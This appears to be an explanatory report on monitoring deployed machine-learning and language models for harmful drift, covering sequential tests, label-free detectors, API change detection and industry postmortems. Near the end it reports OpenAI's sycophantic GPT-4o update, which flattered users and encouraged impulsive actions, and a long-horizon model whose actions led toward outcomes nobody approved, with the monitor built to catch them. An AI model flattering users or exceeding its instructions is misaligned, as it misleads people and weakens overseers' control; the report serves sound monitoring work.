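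The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, which leaves 0.17% for each of 30 nights. If monitoring has no end date, the shares must add up to 5% over infinitely many nights. One option gives night i a share of 6 × 0.05 / (π²i²), but by night 30 this is only about 0.003%, so the test detects little. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that limits corrected this way were looser than those of a sequential method at every sample size they tried, because the correction ignores the overlap between tests.

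### Methods built for continuous monitoring

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the evidence for a change and never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)))

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the latest result x_t before and after the change. To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, the chart adds log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.12 for each right answer. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

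Raising the chart's threshold, h, makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. With h = 6.9, false alarms are on average at least 1,000 labels apart, and the chart detects the rise after roughly 160 labels. With h = 9.2, they are on average at least 10,000 labels apart, and detection takes roughly 210 labels. At 50 labels a night, the higher threshold delays detection by about one night. ADWIN needed about 25 nights to detect the same rise in the earlier example, but unlike the chart, it does not require the two error rates in advance.

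A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. An e-process limits the chance of this ever happening. It works like a series of bets against a hypothesis, here that the model's error rate is at most 10%. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1, doubles it after every wrong answer and multiplies it by 8/9 after every right one. At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. If the team raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 1 in 20. At an error rate of 20%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 70 labels.

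Late changes take much longer to detect. After 1,000 labels at an error rate of 10%, the stake has typically shrunk so far that a rise to 20% would take another 900 labels to detect. The CUSUM chart uses the same factors on a logarithmic scale but avoids this problem by never falling below zero. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

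A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. The probability that all of them contain the true value is at least, say, 95%. For an ordinary confidence interval, this guarantee holds only at one sample size chosen in advance. The intervals in a sequence are wider, but the team can check them as often as it likes. These methods, too, detect larger changes faster. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its method depends inversely on how much the model's average loss has risen.

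### Harmful and harmless shift

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a commercial model that deteriorated in use at the University of Michigan Hospital. The model warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Covid-19 pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model began to give spurious alerts. The hospital deactivated it in April 2020.

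Many other shifts need no response. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate this with two examples of label shift, in which the frequencies of two classes change. In the first, the classes lie far apart and the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. Their formulas imply that the error rate of the best classifier for the old data would rise from 2% to 3%. In the second, the classes overlap and the share of class 1 rises from 25% to 75%, which doubles the error rate from 13% to 26%. Only the second shift would justify retraining, but a test that detects any change in the inputs would raise an alarm for both.

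### Tracking the error rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the model's risk, which is its average loss. The loss can be any bounded measure, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the Brier score. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute an upper confidence limit U for the risk on old labelled data.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, such as five percentage points.
3. As labels arrive after deployment, update a lower limit L_t for the average risk so far, using a confidence sequence.
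4. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

If U fails with probability at most δ_S and the sequence of lower limits L_t fails with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This holds for covariate, label and concept shift, even if the data keep drifting. In their simulations, 1,000 old labels put U about 2.5 points above the measured risk. With a measured error rate of 13% and a tolerance of five points, L_t would have to exceed about 20.5% to raise an alarm. Labels can arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

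One test of the method used a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and applied three kinds of distortion to the digits. Only shifting them sideways or up and down consistently did harm, although to a person this looks like the mildest of the three. In another test, a classifier gave sets of possible labels for photographs with three levels of fog. Only the thickest fog consistently made the sets miss the true label too often. Raising an alarm for every visible change would have been wrong in most of these cases.

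The guarantee concerns the average since deployment, which responds slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 predictions and 20% afterwards, the average reaches 15% only after another 1,000 predictions.

### Replacing labels with estimated errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt this method for teams that get no labels after deployment. They train a second model to estimate the size of the deployed model's error on each input. These estimates are often poor, so their method uses them only to flag inputs likely to have large errors. It uses old labelled data to choose thresholds that catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

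Suppose the second model picks 10% of old inputs: 8% of all old inputs are picked and have large errors, and 2% are picked but do not. After deployment, it picks 18% of new inputs. If false picks still make up at most 2% of all inputs, at least 16% of new inputs have large errors, twice the 8% that the model caught before. The method raises an alarm once the rise exceeds the tolerance and the margins for chance.

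The false-alarm guarantee requires that the share of false picks, averaged over the time since deployment, never exceeds its old value. If the extra 8% were unusual inputs that the deployed model handled well, the alarm would be false. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this requirement in realistic tests.

They compared their method with averaging the estimated errors. On 7,273 artificial shifts in four datasets, their method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simple average detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. But the two methods define harm differently. With true labels, the test for large errors counted 2,971 of the shifts as harmful, while the test for the average error counted 1,218.

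Real shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on 2014 census data from individual US states to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, while simple averaging detected 1%. Only 1.9% of the method's alarms were false. Any rise in the error rate counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

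### D3M

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace estimated errors with disagreement among classifiers that fit the old data about equally well. Their method, D3M, runs in three stages:

1. **Train.** The team trains a network with a variational Bayesian last layer, which gives each input a Gaussian distribution over the class scores. The deployed model answers with the class that has the highest average probability.
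2. **Calibrate.** The program draws a batch of m ordinary inputs that it did not use for training. For each input, it draws scores from the Gaussian, converts them to probabilities and picks a label at random according to those probabilities. It does this 5,000 times for the whole batch and records the largest share of labels that differ from the deployed model's answers. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
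3. **Deploy.** The program computes the same maximum for a batch of m new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above a high quantile of the 1,000 recorded values, such as the 90th percentile for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Suppose labels are drawn at random for 20 ordinary inputs, and each label has a 10% chance of differing from the model's answer. In 5,000 such draws of 20 labels, the largest number of disagreements in a single draw is usually about 8. If the chance rises to 20% on 20 new inputs, the largest number is usually about 11.

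Monitoring requires neither labels nor the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep on the device. It also takes less computation than Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and fine-tunes networks during deployment.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy. They applied a heart-disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. They applied an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, and a cancer detector to Camelyon17 tissue slides from a new hospital. The table shows the percentage of batches that triggered an alarm, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

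| Inputs per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 ± 19 | 40 ± 10 | 89 ± 20 |
| 20 | 25 ± 28 | 45 ± 10 | 93 ± 5 |
| 50 | 69 ± 33 | 74 ± 12 | 99 ± 2 |
| 100 | 93 ± 10 | 91 ± 11 | 100 ± 0 |
| 200 | 99 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 100 ± 0 |

With 50 inputs, Detectron detected 82%, 83% and 96%, so D3M was better only on Camelyon17. D3M's results for heart disease varied widely between runs.

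These rates are probably optimistic. They include only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on ordinary data, and the team kept starting new runs until ten qualified. A hospital could screen its monitor in the same way, because the screening requires no labels. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifted data, and a hospital would not have examples of a future shift. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to these settings.

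The paper also tests D3M on models that predict death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. A model trained on older records lost little or no accuracy on later records through 2021, and D3M raised few false alarms at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, did much worse as the share of patients over 85 increased. D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives. The paper plots the rates for both tests but does not state them. The age shift was extreme, since 7.8% of the oldest group died, compared with 0.8% of the youngest.

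### What D3M's guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to an idealised version of D3M for two-class problems. This version finds the classifier that disagrees most with the deployed model, among all classifiers of a given type with a low error rate on the old data. If no such classifier disagrees more on new data than on old, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, given enough training data. If the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data, the method detects the shift with high probability, given enough inputs.

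The theory assumes that the correct label for each input has not changed, so it does not cover concept shift, such as the change that affected the sepsis model. Even without concept shift, the method can fail if the deployed model is poorly trained, because the maximum disagreement may already be so high on old data that it does not rise during a harmful shift. The detection rate is then about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the team collects.

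The proof also does not establish that higher disagreement means more errors. One of its conditions is that no event's probability differs by more than κ between the old and new inputs. Another is that disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate on the old data. But disagreement is also an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and the two conditions conflict unless κ and ε are both zero. The low false-alarm rate on the later hospital records is therefore better evidence that D3M can ignore harmless shifts than the proof is.

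The practical version of D3M also differs from the ideal one in that it draws labels independently for each input, so 5,000 draws do not produce 5,000 consistent classifiers. As a result, the maximum disagreement depends mostly on the model's average confidence, and D3M is likely to miss inputs on which the model is confident but wrong.

D3M also tests one batch at a time. At a false-alarm rate of 10% per batch, a hospital that tested a new batch every day would have about a 96% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. The hospital would need a much lower rate or a sequential version of the test.

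### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang and colleagues return to tracking risk with labels, but use prediction-powered inference to reduce the number needed. At each step, the team has a few labelled cases and more unlabelled ones. A second model labels all of them, and the program estimates the current risk as

R_t = η × (predicted loss on unlabelled cases) + (true loss on labelled cases) − η × (predicted loss on labelled cases)

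The predicted loss is calculated as if the second model's labels were correct, and η is the weight on the predictions, like λ in *PPI++*. Suppose η is 1, the deployed model is wrong on 15% of labelled cases, and the second model disagrees with it on 12% of labelled cases and 14% of unlabelled ones. The estimated risk is then 15 + 14 − 12 = 17%.

The method averages these estimates over time, computes a lower limit with a confidence sequence and raises an alarm by the same rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is again at most δ_S + δ_T, however inaccurate the second model is. The labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same distribution, and η may depend only on earlier data. The value of η that minimises the variance is

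η = Cov(true loss, predicted loss) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(predicted loss))

with n labelled and N unlabelled cases per step. The program estimates this from the previous 60 steps. A high η has a cost, because it widens the range of possible estimates. With η = 1, a single estimate can lie anywhere from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, which loosens the lower limit. The second model must reduce the variance by enough to make up for this.

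In the experiments on images and language models, each step had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The table shows roughly when each method raised an alarm.

| Task | Risk exceeds limit | Prediction-powered alarm | Alarm from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Questions for a language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

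The method needed 40 fewer labels in the image test and 30 fewer in the question test, which shortened the delay by 20% and 12%, respectively. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm in the image test. Zhang and colleagues set δ_S + δ_T to 0.25 by default, which allows a 25% chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

On images, the deployed model could also provide the substitute labels itself. With the Brier score, the predicted loss reflects the model's confidence, and the alarm came at step 760 instead of 790. A model's own answers can't help estimate its error rate, however.

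The language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several public benchmarks. From step 200, it received harder questions that a larger model had got wrong. Other language models supplied the substitute labels. With GPT-4.1, the alarm came at step 450 on average. With the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it came at step 509, or 528 if η stayed fixed at 1, which was hardly earlier than with labels alone. The measured false-alarm rate stayed below its target.

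The telecommunications test simulated a base station that decodes signals from a phone. As the direction of the signal changed, the station's estimate of the radio channel became outdated and decoding errors increased. Pilot symbols, whose content is known in advance, served as labelled cases, and ordinary data symbols served as unlabelled ones. Prediction-powered monitoring detected the problem earlier on average than monitoring with pilot symbols alone, but the paper does not give the size of the gain. Pilot symbols suit the method well because they provide correct labels at every step. When labels arrive only at some steps, a different version of the method is needed, and it relies on assumptions like those of label-free monitoring for the steps in between.

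### Choosing a method

| Method | Needed after deployment | Limit on false alarms | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | True labels for representative cases | Over the whole deployment, for any shift | Late or small rises in the error rate |
| Amoukou and colleagues | No labels | Over the whole deployment, if false picks do not increase | Errors that the second model does not recognise |
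| D3M | No labels | Per batch, under the assumptions above | Confident errors and concept shift |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few true labels and a second model | Over the whole deployment, for any shift | Late or small rises in the error rate |

A team with few labels can use an alarm that doesn't need labels to decide when to label more cases. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a deeper audit as one response to an alarm from D3M. Suppose the error rate used to be 10%, and after an alarm experts find 20 errors in 100 random cases. If the rate were still 10%, they would find 20 or more errors only about 0.2% of the time. Confident errors may never trigger an alarm, so the team also needs to check some random cases when there has been no alarm.

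## What can be monitored in the outputs of a language model?

When a language model guesses, its answers to the same question often differ, and a team can measure this disagreement without labels. Cheap statistical tests can also show that a provider has changed a model without changing its name. But neither method detects an error that the model makes every time. In two failures that AI companies have described in detail, standard evaluations missed problems that people had noticed.

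### Why a likely sentence may be false

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The probability of an answer s to a prompt x is the product over its tokens:

P(s | x) = Π_i P(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1}, x)

An alert classifier chooses among a few fixed classes, but a language model can express the same meaning in many sentences, which share its probability between them. Suppose a model can answer a question about Australia's capital in four ways:

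| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sydney. | 0.35 |
| Canberra. | 0.25 |
| It's Canberra. | 0.20 |
| The capital is Canberra. | 0.20 |

The most likely sentence is false, although the model gives the right meaning a total probability of 0.65.

The comparison also favors shorter answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12 and one of 40 tokens 0.015, but the longer answer isn't necessarily less likely to be true. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log probability per token. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction but note that it has little theoretical justification.

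Even the total of 0.65 only measures how often the model would give that answer. If a misconception is common in the training text, the model may repeat it with a probability close to 1.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure uncertainty about meaning in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main tests.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this.
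3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups.

If P(c | x) is the probability of meaning c, the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

For the question about Australia, the entropy is 1.36 nats over the four sentences but 0.65 over the two meanings. If a provider does not reveal token probabilities, a discrete version uses the share of sampled answers with each meaning instead. The table shows this version for three invented sets of ten differently worded answers.

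| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All name Paris as the capital of France | 2.30 | 0 |
| Seven name one target for a cancer drug, three name another | 2.30 | 0.61 |
| All repeat the same misconception | 2.30 | 0 |

The second row shows what Farquhar and colleagues call a confabulation, a wrong answer that depends on chance factors such as the random seed. Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations. It cannot detect the misconception in the third row, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

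As with a small ensemble, a small sample can miss a disagreement. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, all ten samples will agree about 60% of the time. The grouping can also fail. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. Open questions cause a similar problem, since ten different good suggestions for a dog's name would have the maximum entropy without any error. If users asked more open questions, the average entropy would rise even if the model worked as well as before.

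### How well the signals find wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three other signals on five sets of questions and six models, using AUROC to measure how well each signal separates wrong answers from right ones.

| Signal | What it requires | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy from token probabilities | Token probabilities for the sampled answers | 0.691 |
| P(True) | The probability of the token for "true", plus a few labelled examples | 0.698 |
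| Classifier on activations | The model's internal values and labelled answers | 0.687 |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers and a model that compares meanings | 0.790 |

P(True) is a form of stated confidence. It is the probability a model gives to "true" when it is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one is true. A model can also write that it is 90% sure, but this number is generated text, so checking its calibration requires labels.

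The activation classifier was a logistic regression on the model's final internal values, trained on 400 labelled questions to predict whether the model's answer was right. It did worse when the labelled questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Such a classifier can learn a pattern that separates right from wrong answers about trivia but doesn't hold for biology. A provider's update to the model could also invalidate the classifier, because the same internal values might no longer have the same meaning. Semantic entropy has no training set that could become outdated, but a threshold set on old questions can become outdated.

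None of these figures shows whether a score is calibrated, and a team would need labelled answers to convert semantic entropy into a probability of error. The six models date from 2023, so the ranking may differ for current ones. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might become more competitive for very capable models.

A long answer can contain both true and false claims. In one test of whether semantic entropy can identify the false ones, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and researchers extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy over a claim's questions identified false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. But P(True) was slightly better once the system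 rejected more than 20% of the claims.

Simpler measures of agreement compare words instead of meanings. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a set of tools for detecting false statements, counts how often each word of an answer, or a very similar word, appears in other sampled answers. An answer is more suspicious if its words rarely appear in the others. This takes little computation, but it can miss contradictions, because "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share almost all their words.

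A judge model can detect errors that the monitored model makes consistently, provided that the judge doesn't make the same ones. But its raw scores need correcting with human labels because they can be biased, as Lee et al. and Arawjo found. The judge can also change over time. In the earlier example, the judge rejected 70% of wrong answers and gave a raw score of 66% to a model that was right 60% of the time. If an update to the judge raised its rejection rate for wrong answers to 80%, the raw score would fall to 62%, even though the monitored model had not changed. A team can check for such changes by having the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers.

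### A changed model behind an unchanged name

Most users reach a language model through an API, which receives prompts and returns answers. The provider can change the model, its instructions or its hardware without telling users. According to Futurism, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between its March and June versions.

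In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On such a test, always answering "prime" scores 100% and always answering "composite" scores zero, though neither requires any ability to identify primes. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the decline disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study did not show a loss of capability.

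A revised version of the study gives a smaller fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. If half the numbers in the revised test were prime, a model that always answered "prime" would score 50%, not 84%, so the claim that all the versions were equally bad may be too strong. The criticism of the original test is still right.

Later methods test only whether the outputs have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of answers from an API with a sample from a reference, which can be the original model or the same API at an earlier date. They measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The test statistic is

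average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the API sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

For example, if these averages are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.11, the statistic is 0.05. If both samples came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To see how large the statistic can be by chance alone, the program shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recomputes it each time.

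With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as coarser rounding of the weights, at a false-positive rate of 5%. It could also detect extra training on computer code, even though the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles. In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. One provider's version of a Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was.

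A difference is not necessarily harmful, since differences in accuracy on a programming test explained only about 39% of the variation in the statistic between pairs of endpoints. A pass does not prove equality either. All endpoints of the provider Together AI passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantisation (rounding weights to save computation). The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test to audit unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, also warns that a pass does not certify that a service is serving the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

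### Cheaper tests for continuous use

Checking an API every hour requires a much cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages each token's log probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods.

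The team tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. The table also shows the estimated cost of monitoring one endpoint hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals for the first and last methods overlap, so the clear advantage of log probabilities is their lower cost. Model equality testing did worse here than in its original paper because many of the changes were tiny, some as small as a single training step.

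Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. Hourly tests at a 5% false-positive rate would give about 440 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said it made changes regularly. The true number of changes and the false-alarm rate are therefore unknown.

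Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the output text. They look for prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, and send them at a temperature close to zero. Temperature T divides the scores before the softmax, as in temperature scaling. If one token's score exceeds the other's by Δ, its probability is

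p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.02. At temperature T = 1, that token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.505, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At T = 0.01, it rises to 0.88. If the token had already been ahead by one point, the model at T = 0.01 would have chosen it every time both before and after the update, and the test would have missed the change.

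The program finds suitable prompts by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers vary between repeats. For most of the APIs tested, finding them took fewer than 1,500 requests. Detection then costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier methods that use only the output text, and it works about as well as methods that use log probabilities.

### Anthropic's degraded responses in 2025

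Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected its Claude models between August and early September. None was a deliberate change to a model.

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.
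- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- Code deployed in the same week exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase to that day's traffic change.

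Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause.

Averages over all requests hide a fault like the first one. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally made errors on 10% of requests and misrouting raised this to 30%. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.16 percentage points, and a random sample would need about 135,000 labels for its 95% margin of error to be that small. If 16% were misrouted, the overall rate would rise by 3.2 points, and about 340 labels would be enough. A monitor that sent one request an hour, like that of Chauvin and colleagues, would at first have reached a wrong server only about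 once every five days. Comparing how each group of servers answered the same prompts would have tested for the fault more directly.

A simple rule can catch the stray characters without such statistics, for example by flagging Thai text in an answer to an English question. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It has also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

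### OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem from early usage and feedback. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

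OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released a model update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no deployment evaluation for it. It gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

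The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by how often users give a thumbs up or down, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so training on them could both make the model more sycophantic and improve its trial results.

Most automatic signals would not have helped either. Semantic entropy is low when a model flatters users consistently. A test for changed outputs would have raised an alarm, but OpenAI already knew the model had changed. Detecting the problem required a direct measure of sycophancy or people who read the answers and whose judgment influenced the decision to release. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations and block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good.

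Users' reactions were the best early signal at Anthropic but were misleading in OpenAI's trial. Complaints about broken answers and ratings of pleasant ones measure different things, so a team that combines them into one satisfaction score could miss broken answers or pleasant but poor ones.

### Sequences of actions

An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by running programs or sending messages. A monitor that scores each action separately can miss an unusual sequence of ordinary actions. Suppose that, in 1,000 past sessions, an agent read customer records in 300 and sent a file outside the company in 200. If the two actions were independent, about 60 sessions would contain both. If the agent never sent a file outside the company after reading customer records in any of those sessions, the true rate of that sequence is probably below 0.3%, so a new case is unusual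 even though both actions are common.

Checking each action separately also multiplies false alarms, as running a test every night does. At a false-positive rate of 1% per action, a session of 200 actions has an 87% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent.

A monitor has to relate the actions to the task and to the limits that the user set, because even a common sequence of actions may violate an instruction given an hour earlier. It can't flag every sequence that it hasn't seen before. With 50 kinds of action, there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences of 20 steps, so almost every long session is new, and an unusual sequence may be a good solution to an unusual problem.

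OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this approach for a model that works alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, each step could look acceptable on its own, but the sequence led towards an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

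OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, but says the first version was deliberately cautious and it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Because the replays came from known failures, they provide little evidence of how well the monitor catches new kinds of failure. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it could only report those that the monitor or users noticed.

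## How does monitoring a system's outputs differ from classifying astronomical alerts?

A broker classifies objects one at a time, while a team that monitors an AI system usually wants to know whether its outputs as a whole have become worse. Quality can fall even when every answer looks normal, so an anomaly detector may miss the change. Methods based on random samples of checked cases work for both tasks. Anomaly detectors need adapting for AI monitoring, which also has no good substitute for the spectra and physical simulations that astronomers use to test their classifiers.

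### One object or a whole period

An alert filter is a set of rules that each alert either passes or fails. Rubin Observatory gives the example of a filter that accepts an object if it is brighter than 21st magnitude, was discovered less than six days ago and has two previous detections. A single find can justify the whole search. Fink flagged the supernova SN 2023mtp after an early outburst, in a stream of roughly 200,000 alerts a night, and that one object would not have noticeably changed any nightly average.

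In monitoring, the only change may be in an average, such as the error rate. Suppose an AI system answers 10,000 requests a day, and its error rate rises from 2% to 3%. It now gives 300 wrong answers a day instead of 200. The extra 100 may be the same kinds of mistake as before, so there may be no single answer that looks unusual.

If the team knows the old error rate p₀, it can test for a rise to p₁ by checking n random answers. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise in a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it needs

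n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With an old error rate of 2% and a new one of 3%, the sample size n is about 1,750. The team would expect 35 errors at the old rate and about 52 at the new one, and would count 47 or more as a rise. At 200 labels a day, the test takes nine days, during which the system gives about 900 extra wrong answers.

The nine-day test assumes that the team already knows the old error rate. If the team has to estimate that rate, it needs about 3,800 labels from before the rise and as many from after it, or 19 days of labelling for each period. The test also allows only one look at the data, whereas the team can check a CUSUM chart after every label. A chart designed for these two error rates, with false alarms 50 days apart on average, would take an average of about 1,000 labels, or five days, to detect the rise.

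An anomaly detector would be a poor substitute for these labels. Suppose it flags 1% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The rise in errors would increase the expected number of flags from 108 to 112 a day, while chance alone makes the daily count vary by about ten. The team would need more than seven weeks of flags to have the same 80% chance of detecting the rise. A harmless change in the requests that raised the flag rate for right answers from 1% to 1.04% would produce about the same increase in flags.

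The rise is easier to find if the extra errors are concentrated. Suppose there are 20 equally common types of request, and the error rate rises from 2% to 22% in only one of them. Checking 15 answers of each type takes 300 labels. If the team raises an alarm when any type has three or more errors, it has about a 67% chance of detecting the problem and a 6% chance of a false alarm. But with the same 300 labels, the team would probably miss a rise spread evenly over all types.

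### Who decides what is right?

A spectrum usually settles what type of object an astronomer has found, but not always. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues compared four spectra of SN 2023mtp with a library of known supernovae. The best matches came from three types, and no template fitted all four spectra. For two of the spectra, the closest match was a star torn apart by a black hole, but the light curve made that explanation unlikely.

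Labels that are easier to obtain are wrong more often. *Real-bogus classification for the Zwicky Transient Facility using deep learning* (2019) examined detections that most volunteers had not accepted as real and that an older classifier had also scored low. About 30% were real. Most of these were variable stars photographed in difficult conditions, which the volunteers could not have recognised without the light curves.

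In all these cases there is a fact about the object, and more data would help establish it. Some of an AI system's answers can be checked in the same way, such as whether a number is prime. Whether other answers are acceptable depends on a policy. If a user asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, one company may want the system to answer with a warning, and another may want it to refer the user to a doctor. Studying the answer more closely cannot show which policy is right.

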